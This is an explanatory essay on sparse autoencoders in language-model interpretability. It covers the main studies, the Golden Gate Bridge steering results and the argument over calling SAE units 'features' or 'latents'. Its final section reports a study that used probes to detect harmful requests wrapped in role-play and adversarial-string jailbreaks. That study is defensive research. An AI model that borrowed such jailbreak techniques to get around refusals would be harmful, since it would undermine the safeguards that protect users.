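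Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one dictionary that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. They accepted that the sparsity penalty might be too strong, but thought the model itself probably treats these contexts separately to some extent. A model with a dedicated response to "the" in physics text can predict the noun phrases of physics more sharply than one that separately raises the probability of words that follow "the" and of physics vocabulary, then adds the two effects.

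### Recognisable directions in Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They tied the encoder's weights to the decoder's because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the one that represents it. Training on 5 to 50 million activations took under an hour on a single GPU.

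To measure how recognisable the latents were, they had GPT-4 write a label for each one and scored how well a second language model could predict the latent's activity from that label. A perfect prediction scores 1. These are the first five latents from layer 1, in the arbitrary order of the dictionary:

| GPT-4's label, abridged | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially last names | 0.33 |
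| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, less strongly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

All five labels are easy to understand, but the second has no predictive value. The highest-scoring latent has several apparently unrelated triggers, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a latent represents a single clear concept.

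The comparison with other methods is more informative than the individual scores. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents against equal numbers of directions from four alternatives: the coordinate axes of the stream, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. ICA looks for directions whose values depart most from a bell curve, which tends to pick out directions with occasional large values.

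The latents scored far higher than all four alternatives in the early layers. ICA, the best of the four, had caught up by layer 4, and in the final layer the latents were barely ahead. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that later latents are harder to label because their meaning lies partly in their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown. When the scoring used only randomly chosen text, without the passages that activated the latents most, all the scores fell but the latents kept their lead.

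The stream's coordinate axes were no easier to interpret than random directions, as expected if the coordinates mean little. In MLP layers, many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but so many others were dead that, in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score.

One result complicates the inference that recognisable latents are the model's own features. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions produced latents about as recognisable as those of larger dictionaries. If the stream holds more features than dimensions, the small dictionaries must have missed or merged most of them.

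### Editing one name

Cunningham and colleagues also used the indirect object identification task to test whether the latents isolate the information behind a particular prediction. In a typical example, Alice and Bob go to a shop, Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model should predict "Bob".

They first ran the model on a version of the sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob and recorded the latents' values. Then they ran it on the original sentence and, at one layer, moved selected latents to their values from the Vanessa version:

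x′ = x + Σ (vⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ

Here zⱼ is latent j's value on the original sentence, vⱼ is its value on the Vanessa version, and the sum covers only the selected latents. If a latent for "Bob" went from 4 to 0 and one for "Vanessa" went from 0 to 3, the edit would subtract four times the "Bob" latent's direction and add three times the "Vanessa" latent's direction. The rest of the activation stays the same, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

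The researchers used a search procedure to rank the latents by usefulness, then measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence as they edited more of them. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, they could get equally close with fewer and smaller edits to latents than to PCA components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. However, the sparsest dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so the researchers could not get as close with them as with the others, however many latents they edited.

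This is evidence that a few latents can capture the difference between two sentences. It doesn't show that they are the model's own units, since PCA is a weak baseline and a different sparse dictionary might do equally well. Cunningham and colleagues also found that accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly as they varied the sparsity penalty, with no bend in the curve to single out a particular number of active latents. They took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition, but said that confirming it would need many more experiments.

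The dictionaries also left out information the model uses. Replacing the stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, roughly the difference in uncertainty between 25 and 40 equally likely next tokens.

### Effects and recurrence in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a much simpler case, the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Anthropic later applied much of their reasoning to the residual stream, although this study did not examine it. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and focused on one with 4,096.

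One of its latents responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active and 98% of those on which it was highly active. No neuron behaved similarly, and the one whose activity matched most closely responded to a mixture of other languages. One of the researchers also scored how well a single explanation fitted each latent or neuron, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable.

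A recognisable latent might still reflect the text rather than the model. Arabic characters occur together, and any network that passes them along will have different activations for Arabic and English. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in the transformer and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the others fired on arbitrary-looking parts of broad contexts such as computer code. The researchers concluded that training had given the original model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

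The researchers' other answer was to test how the latents affect the model's output. SAE training uses no information about a latent's effect on the output, so if a latent that responds to Arabic also makes Arabic output more likely, the match is independent evidence for the interpretation. Removing the Arabic latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When the researchers held latents at high values, the model generated text that fitted the latents' apparent meanings.

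To test whether the latents recur, the researchers trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, then trained an SAE on it. They matched each latent in the first SAE with the one in the second whose activity was most similar across about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way, and the Arabic latent's correlation was 0.91. This makes it unlikely that the typical latent is an accident of one training run. But the matches could come from the architecture and data the transformers shared, or from the training method the SAEs shared.

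Bricken and colleagues took what they called an agnostic position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". But the recurrence of latents suggested to them that "features have some existence beyond individual models". They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries return coarser versions of it. This would explain why a latent in a small SAE often splits into several more specific ones in a larger SAE. They also considered that some features might occupy several dimensions, in which case there may be no correct number of latents.

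### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Training on the stream also takes less compute than training on the wider MLP layers. And because the stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, it can combine the parts of a feature that the model builds up over several of them.

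They trained three SAEs, using a ReLU and an L1 penalty:

| Width | Share of latents dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was left unexplained. Millions of latents also never fired.

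The latents did not simply duplicate neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of latents from the smallest SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers, and 82% of the latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron. In a separate comparison of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, another Claude model could explain and predict the latents' activity significantly better than the neurons'.

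### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known latent in this work comes from the largest SAE and responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues asked whether the bridge is present when the latent is active, and whether changing the latent has effects that fit the label.

For the first, they collected roughly 1,000 tokens on which the latent was active and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the label fitted each one, from 0 for text unrelated to the bridge to 3 for text that the label describes cleanly. Nearly all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

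The weak activations might occur because the model uses strength to represent confidence or relatedness, because the SAE separates neighbouring concepts poorly, or because the label is slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues could not say which applied, but argued that strong activations matter more because they affect the model's behaviour most. They chose this latent because its meaning was straightforward, so its results don't indicate how a typical latent would do.

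The test covered only tokens on which the latent fired, so it could not show how often the latent fails to fire when the bridge is mentioned, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure. As a basic check, they ran the model on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In every example, the Golden Gate latent had the highest average activation of any latent.

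The Golden Gate Bridge latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. To find the latents specific to one such picture, the researchers excluded any that also fired on a photograph of Taylor Swift, and the Golden Gate latent ranked first among the rest. This is some of the strongest evidence that the direction belongs to the model. An SAE trained only on text could not have learned to associate pictures with words, so Sonnet itself must map both to activations with something in common.

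However, that shared information may be spread across several units. The latent was the most active of several with related meanings on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". Others responded to the word "bridge" in many languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

### What steering adds

To test the latent's effects, Templeton and colleagues fixed it at ten times its highest observed value in the SAE's training data. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed only this latent in the reconstruction, and added the error back. They did this at every token, so all later layers received the altered stream.

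In its announcement, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic reported that when asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it was an AI model and had none. With the latent amplified, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". It brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question, even when the bridge was irrelevant. The researchers had chosen the label by looking at text that activates the latent, and the label still predicted the effect of amplifying it in other contexts.

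Steering with a tenfold amplification can work, though, even if the latent's direction is a poor approximation of the one the model uses. Suppose later layers detect the bridge along a direction u, and the latent's direction d has a cosine of only 0.3 with it. Setting the latent to ten times its maximum would shift the activation's component along u by three times that maximum. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results typically required values outside the normal range, perhaps because related latents usually fire together and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

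Steering also worked with more abstract latents. One in the smallest SAE fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When Templeton and colleagues amplified it on correct code, Sonnet produced a false error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. A latent that tracked only particular words would be unlikely to behave this way. The researchers suspected, however, that many other latents represent other kinds of error.

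Evidence from latents at their normal strengths bears more directly on what the model does by itself. Templeton and colleagues gave the model one prompt that asked for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant had played. They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much this weakened the answer "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects responded to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt instead asked for the team's biggest rival, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

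These latents fit the intermediate steps a person might take to answer the question, though the Lakers latent ranked only 70th by strength of activation and the California latent 97th. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, they found that the important latents mostly reflected the input or the final answer, with no interesting steps in between. They suspected that in those cases the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer.

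### Concepts without a latent

If an SAE recovered the model's features, one might expect it to contain a latent for each concept the model can use. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found.

For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance that an SAE had a latent for a concept depended on how often the concept's name appeared in text. A latent became more likely than not when that frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, an SAE would need around a billion live latents to be likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

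A concept can be present in the model's activations without having its own latent. Templeton and colleagues noted that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. But if latents can combine this way, it is harder to tell which ones correspond to single features of the model and which are pieces of a description that happens to fit. Which concepts get their own latent also depends partly on the SAE's size. It may depend on the SAE's training text too, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of that text from the effect of the model's training text because the two were so similar.

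### What the developers claimed

In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a short summary of the one-layer results, presented features as "better units of analysis than individual neurons". Anthropic went further when it announced the Sonnet results. It argued that the latents were probably "a faithful part" of the model's internal picture of the world and of how the model uses that picture, because changing them changed the model's behaviour to match.

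In the accompanying paper, Templeton and colleagues expressed more reservations. They had no ground truth to check their latents against, and the mixture of reconstruction and sparsity they optimised was only a proxy for what they wanted. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. With current methods, finding them in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. They considered superposition a useful but not very thoroughly tested theory, and thought it quite plausible that some features span several dimensions. They also warned against treating a latent as evidence of behaviour. A latent for deception doesn't show that the model lies, because it may help the model recognise lies in what it reads.

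Anthropic's summaries of this work have since become more cautious. In the abstract of the 2026 version of their paper, Templeton and colleagues state one of these reservations, that they "lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations". In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work with nearer-term benefits.

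## The view that they should be called latents, not features

Anthropic's researchers kept calling an SAE's units "features" even while doubting that the units matched anything in the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team switched to "latents", the term Lieberum and colleagues use in their 2024 paper on Gemma Scope. The paper barely explained the choice, so one of its co-authors, Lewis Smith, argued for it separately.

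Smith's complaint is that researchers use "feature" for three different things:

- a property of the input, such as being in English
- the pattern of activity with which a network represents that property
- a unit of an SAE, or of any other method for finding such patterns

A researcher can therefore write that a network represents features with linear features, and that feature 3242 recovers one of them. Smith calls this sloppy at best and says that at worst it begs the question, because researchers still have to find out whether an SAE's units match the model's representations.

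Suppose someone reports that Anthropic found 12 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. If "feature" means a unit of an SAE, the report is true, since the largest SAE had about 12 million live latents. If it means a representation that Sonnet uses, counting latents doesn't support the report, because an SAE of a different width would have given a different count for the same model.

Smith proposes keeping "feature" for the property and for the model's representation of it, and using "latent" for the SAE's unit. Instead of writing that Sonnet has a Golden Gate Bridge feature, a researcher would write that Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge feature linearly and that an SAE latent recovers this representation well. The longer sentence contains two claims, either of which could be false. Sonnet might represent the bridge nonlinearly, or the representation might be linear but the latent might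 recover it poorly.

The same separation applies to numbers. Researchers can ask whether a network represents numbers and, if it does, in what format: how many dimensions the representation takes up, where in the model it sits and what shape it has. Whether a latent in a particular SAE describes that representation well is a separate question. In a reply to a comment on the 2024 essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith also treats linearity and interpretability as logically independent. Everything in a model might correspond to a property people can understand, yet the model might store those properties in a format more complicated than directions.

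### What would make a latent a feature

Smith's proposal leaves open what would qualify a latent as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" in 2022.

The most permissive definition of a feature is any function of the input. "Toy Models of Superposition" objects that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. A more basic problem for the residual stream is that an activation's projection onto any direction is a function of the input, so a random direction would count as a feature.

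They also considered defining features as properties that people can understand. If AlphaFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, discovered a chemical structure before any chemist recognised it, this definition would exclude that structure. It would also include properties that have nothing to do with the model. For example, people can understand what it means for a page to contain a prime number of letters, but there is little reason to expect a language model to track this.

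Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with another definition in mind. Under this definition, a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network will reliably give its own neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they keep appearing in sufficiently sophisticated vision models. Elhage and colleagues admitted that the definition is slightly circular, and they thought it important not to settle on a definition too early. This one is also hard to apply to a latent. Nobody can train a network of unspecified size to see whether it has a neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge. If a still larger network replaced that neuron with several narrower ones, the definition would give no rule for choosing between the two networks.

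Later definitions use different criteria. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. They deliberately don't require features to be understandable to people. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can fool an image classifier, which suggests to them that networks rely on patterns people don't recognise.

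*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review, adds a causal condition by defining a feature for a concept as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the concept and also affects the model's behaviour in relation to it. Elsewhere the review describes SAEs as producing thousands of features, many of which "may be non-causal or illusory". Something non-causal is not a feature under the review's definition, so "features" must mean "latents" in that passage. Smith was worried about this slip, which occurs here even though the review defines the term carefully.

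*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists four current uses of "feature": a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a part of the network that helps explain some behaviour). It calls the dictionary element the "dominant current usage". The paper itself defines a feature in purely geometric terms, as any subspace of a representation, and treats whether that subspace means anything as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

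| A feature is … | Does an SAE latent qualify? |
|---|---|
| any function of the input | Always, and so does a random direction |
| a property that people can understand | If someone can work out what it responds to |
| a property that gets a neuron in a large enough network | Nobody can check |
| a unit that can't be broken down further | Doubtful if it splits into several latents in a wider SAE |
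| a structure that predicts a concept and affects related behaviour | If it passes tests of both |
| any subspace | Always, and so does a random direction |

The claim that latents are features is therefore trivial under two of these definitions. Under the others, it needs evidence about each latent, which training an SAE doesn't provide.

### Vehicle and content

Smith's proposal still leaves "feature" with two meanings, the property and the model's representation of it. Iwan Williams, a philosopher who works on representation in minds and brains, traced this ambiguity through the field's best-known papers in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). An influential 2020 paper on image classifiers describes features as "connected by weights", which puts them inside the network, but also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are in the picture. Elhage and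 colleagues usually treat a feature as something a neuron responds to, such as the colour red, but they also call curve detectors a feature, even though these are neurons.

Philosophers have separate terms for the two. The content of a representation is what it represents, and the vehicle is whatever inside the system does the representing. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Smith's three meanings fit this distinction as follows:

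| Meaning of "feature" | Philosophical term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property of the input | Content, if the model represents it | The text is about the Golden Gate Bridge |
| The model's representation | Vehicle | The pattern in Sonnet's residual stream that stands for the bridge |
| Unit of an SAE | Neither: it is a guess at a vehicle | One of 34 million entries in an SAE's code |

A model can represent a text as having a property that the text lacks. Suppose a model misclassifies a passage in Occitan as French. Its representation for "this is French" is active, although the passage is not in French. If a latent labeled "French" fires on that passage, the SAE may have captured the model's state correctly, and the error is in the model. A researcher who uses "feature" for both the property and the representation will find it hard to describe this case.

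Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a vehicle must interact causally with other vehicles and ultimately help to generate the system's behaviour. A latent's value does neither in ordinary use, because the language model runs without the SAE. The latent's decoder direction is a better candidate for a vehicle because it lies in the same space as the model's activations, so it may match a direction that later layers read. Showing that it does requires evidence about those layers.

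Using separate terms also distinguishes research questions about content, such as whether language models represent causal facts about the world or only how words are distributed in text, from those about vehicles, such as when a property gets its own neuron and when it gets a direction that mixes neurons. Williams and colleagues credit the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that talk of "features" makes it easy to forget how many kinds of content there are. A model might represent whole propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France, as well as objects and properties.

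One comment on Williams's essay drew a distinction that these terms don't capture, between looking for features through the local statistics of activations and looking for them through their effect on the whole computation. An SAE uses local statistics, but a vehicle in the philosophers' sense has to qualify by its effect on the whole computation.

### One circle, several latents

In real models, all three meanings refer to different things for the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days in order around a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each day is a seventh of a turn further round, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), next to Monday. Moving forward two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. The same rotation takes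 Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday, so the end of the week needs no special rule.

The circle takes up two dimensions, and splitting it into two one-dimensional features would misdescribe it. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation divides it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place might be independent, and breeds of dog might never be active together if each breed has its own direction. The coordinates of the circle are not independent, because a horizontal value of 0.62 leaves only two possible vertical values, 0.78 and −0.78. One coordinate usually can't be ignored either, since no straight line passes through more than two of the seven days. Real activations are messier than seven points, so the researchers measured how reducible a feature is.

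Training an SAE for sparsity encourages it to cover such a circle with many latents. With four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of the two axes, Monday needs one active latent and each of the other six days needs two, an average of about 1.9. With seven latents, one pointing at each day, every day needs only one. An L1 penalty also favours the seven, because Tuesday's activations sum to 0.62 + 0.78 = 1.40 with four latents and to 1 with seven.

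Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional features by looking at groups of latents. Latents that cover the same plane tend to have similar decoder directions, so they grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. They found circles for the days of the week and the months in both GPT-2 small and the open model Mistral 7B, and a circle for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. When they ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how irreducible they were, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

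Here the model has a single two-dimensional representation of one property of the text, its day of the week, but the SAE has several latents for it. A researcher who calls each latent a feature will therefore count several features. Any list of their labels will also omit the order of the days, which lies in the angles between the latents. Positions between the seven points are meaningful too. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations shifted along the circle towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively.

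### Whether the models use the circle

A circle might be a by-product of how the names of the days occur in text, with no role in the model's computation. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave three models simple calendar problems, such as which day comes two days after Monday.

| Model | Correct on days, out of 49 | Correct on months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
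| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

In Llama and Mistral, they then edited the activation at the token that names the day or month. They moved its position on the circle to that of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about that day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and concluded that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

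For these edits, the researchers had located the circle with a probe trained on the calendar prompts. The plane they had found earlier by grouping the SAE's latents worked nearly as well. They measured success by subtracting the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58 with the probe and −2.01 with the SAE's plane. When they applied both at layer 6 without refitting, the probe left the two answers about level, at 0.03, but the SAE's plane still gave −2.32.

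A group of the SAE's latents thus covered a plane that Mistral uses, but no single latent could represent it. Engels and colleagues themselves question whether individual latents are the right units for explaining a model's computation if some features have several dimensions.

The researchers found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them. GPT-2 has a circle for the days of the week but still gets most of the sums wrong, so finding a circle doesn't establish what a model does with it.

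### The case for keeping "feature"

Smith's opponents can point out that papers, software and public explanations have called these units features for years. The comment on Williams's essay suggested that the word may be too established to replace. Changing the term also makes older work harder to search and compare.

Authors can avoid confusion by defining their terms. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines a feature as one of the numbers that represent an input, which for an SAE is the activation of a single latent neuron. It defines an "interpretable feature" as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. Under these definitions, calling something a feature does not imply that it is interpretable, just as any column of a data table can be a feature in ordinary statistics.

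*Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* defends a looser use of "feature", provided people know what each of them means by it. Its example is a model that sorts pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. The model can be described as having two features, redness and cubeness, or four, one for each kind of object. The two-feature description may be closer to the computation, but the four-feature one is still useful because a tester can check one case at a time instead of every possible picture. Seven latents for the days of the week would be a description by cases too. The essay accepts that such a description may go wrong in new situations where the network itself doesn't.

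"Latent" is ambiguous too. In statistics, a latent variable is a hidden quantity that helps to generate the data. Joshi and colleagues use the word this way for the true underlying factors that researchers in a neighbouring field, causal representation learning, try to recover from observations. A reader with that background could take "SAE latent" to mean a true hidden factor, which is the claim Smith wanted to avoid by using the word.

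Machine-learning researchers also use "latent" for a network's own activations. The abstract of Lieberum and colleagues' paper describes splitting a network's "latent representations" into "seemingly interpretable features", but the body calls the results latents. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025), which applies SAEs to a model of 3D data, the "latent vector" is the model's activation and the SAE's directions are features. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes an SAE as breaking "the latent" into a set of features, which reverses Smith's terms.

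These objections show that "latent" needs a qualifier. "SAE latent" removes most of the ambiguity, since it can hardly refer to the language model's activation. "SAE feature" helps less. It identifies the unit's source, but readers may still assume that the SAE has found a feature of the model. A definition prevents this only for readers who remember it, and the 2026 review shows that authors can lose track of their own definitions.

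### How researchers use the words now

Both words remain in use. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports that latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens reflect something in the model and are not mere artefacts of training. The title states this finding by using the two words in different senses. If they meant the same thing, it would be true by definition that latents are features. A footnote defines "latent" as an entry in the SAE's sparse hidden layer, but the abstract says that an edit to the activations suppresses new "dense features" in retrained SAEs, where "latents" would fit the footnote's definition.

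*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows Smith's usage closely. It uses "feature" for a ground-truth concept that the model operates on, and "latent" for a learned SAE direction that "may encode such a feature". Other recent papers keep the older term, as in the title of *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), or use both. One paragraph of *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) calls the same units "SAE latents", "SAE features" and, if they never activate, "dead features".

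Google DeepMind uses different words for different audiences. In the technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues write about latents. The company's public page on Gemma Scope says the tools break the model into millions of "features", each "essentially a detector" that activates when the AI recognises a specific concept. The public description implies that each unit stands for one concept and that the model recognises it. The researchers changed their terminology to avoid those assumptions.

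*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) keeps Smith's distinction but uses different terms. It calls the SAE's units "features" and the things they should match "concepts", and examines how closely the two correspond one to one. If an SAE has fewer features than the layer has concepts, it must either miss some concepts or make one feature cover several. If it has more, some features will go unused or duplicate others. The comparison works because the paper has separate words for the two things it compares, and "latents" and "features" would serve equally well.

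## The view that a dictionary is a tool and need not be the true one

The argument over "feature" and "latent" matters most to people who think a model has a definite set of features for an SAE to find. Other researchers judge an SAE by how useful it is. On this view, two SAEs of different widths can describe the same layer differently and both be useful. A shop might similarly sort its customers into five groups to plan its advertising and fifty to plan its stock, without expecting either to be the true number of kinds of customer.

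In a 2025 discussion of a Google DeepMind study, one researcher similarly wrote that SAEs belong with clustering algorithms and other methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data, and will not discover the "true representational directions" of a model. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed and had already been treating SAEs as a kind of clustering loosely linked to the model's mechanisms.

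### Different explanations for different purposes

Williams and colleagues give this view a philosophical basis. They object to the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", a single natural way to divide a network into parts, whatever anyone is trying to explain. Biologists don't rely on this assumption. They may explain an animal's behaviour by the firing of its neurons, and the firing of a neuron by the opening and closing of ion channels. The second explanation accounts for one part of the first but doesn't replace it, and the ion channels are no more real than the neuron.

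Philosophers call this position explanatory pluralism. It holds that understanding a system often takes several models that divide it up in different ways, each suited to a different purpose. One researcher may want to control a language model's outputs and another to detect deception, and the best dictionary for control may not be the best for detection.

In feature splitting, one latent in a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. If a model has one correct set of features, at least one of the two SAEs is wrong, and researchers lack a principled way to tell which. A pluralist can instead treat the two SAEs as describing the model at different levels of detail. The advice to choose a dictionary's size to suit the task rests on the same idea.

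Pluralism doesn't make every dictionary acceptable. Williams and colleagues want a decomposition to support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They distinguish mechanistic models from descriptive ones, which leave out a system's causal structure, and a dictionary might summarise activations neatly but still be only descriptive. The comparison with biology is also imperfect, because ion channels are parts of neurons, whereas nothing in ordinary SAE training makes the latents of a wide SAE parts of the latents of a narrow one.

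### Discovering concepts and acting on them

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* argues that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts but may be less effective for acting on known ones. It argues that this distinction separates the field's successes from its failures.

To detect a known concept, such as whether a message asks for medical advice, one can collect messages that do and messages that don't, then train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations for them. The probe finds the direction that best separates the two groups. To steer the model, one can subtract one group's average activation from the other's and add the difference, called a steering vector, to the residual stream. Both directions come from examples of the concept. An SAE's directions are trained to reconstruct activations in general, so it may not have one that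 suits the task.

A probe can't help someone who doesn't know what to look for, because there is nothing to label. An SAE offers thousands of candidates, and a researcher can check which of them are active when the model does something strange. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, made the same distinction in his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said SAEs were "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but did worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the team already knew the concept it wanted.

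The position paper drew its distinction after several negative results had appeared, so their agreement with the distinction is weak support for it. The results themselves are more informative.

### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Lewis Smith, who had argued for the word "latent", co-led a Google DeepMind study of whether SAEs help with a task that people care about for reasons unrelated to interpretability. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect prompts in which a user asks a chat model to help with something harmful.

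They made the task harder by adding text to the prompts. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a passage designed to get the model to comply. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocuous, such as the number of words in the request. They tested the methods on datasets, jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that were absent from the training data.

| | Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
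|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench, prompts that only look toxic, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play and a string of adversarial text | Two others |
| Innocuous instructions | Count the words; ignore one instruction | Use capitals; find synonyms |
| Number of examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The researchers trained a linear probe on the residual stream at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, along with sparse probes that could use only a few SAE latents. They expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar data but thought the sparse probes might do better on unfamiliar data. They reasoned that a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

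The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single latent did worse, though it came close in some cases. Probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the sparse probes, almost perfect on familiar data, lost more accuracy on unfamiliar data than the linear probe did.

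They checked whether the SAEs had been at a disadvantage. The original SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. Training them further on such replies improved the sparse probes, but they still did worse than the linear probe. The SAEs' reconstructions were also missing some of the relevant information. A probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activation scored less than 0.003 lower on familiar test data, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data.

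Smith and colleagues could not tell why the latents did worse than the linear probe. Perhaps Gemma has no single concept of harmful intent, and the probe combines many related ones. In that case, an SAE could describe the model correctly and still lack a latent for the task. Alternatively, Gemma may have the concept and the SAE failed to learn it. The first explanation is compatible with latents being the model's features, while the second would be evidence against it. Someone who only needs a detector doesn't have to know which is right, because the linear probe is better in either case.

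### Probing and steering more widely

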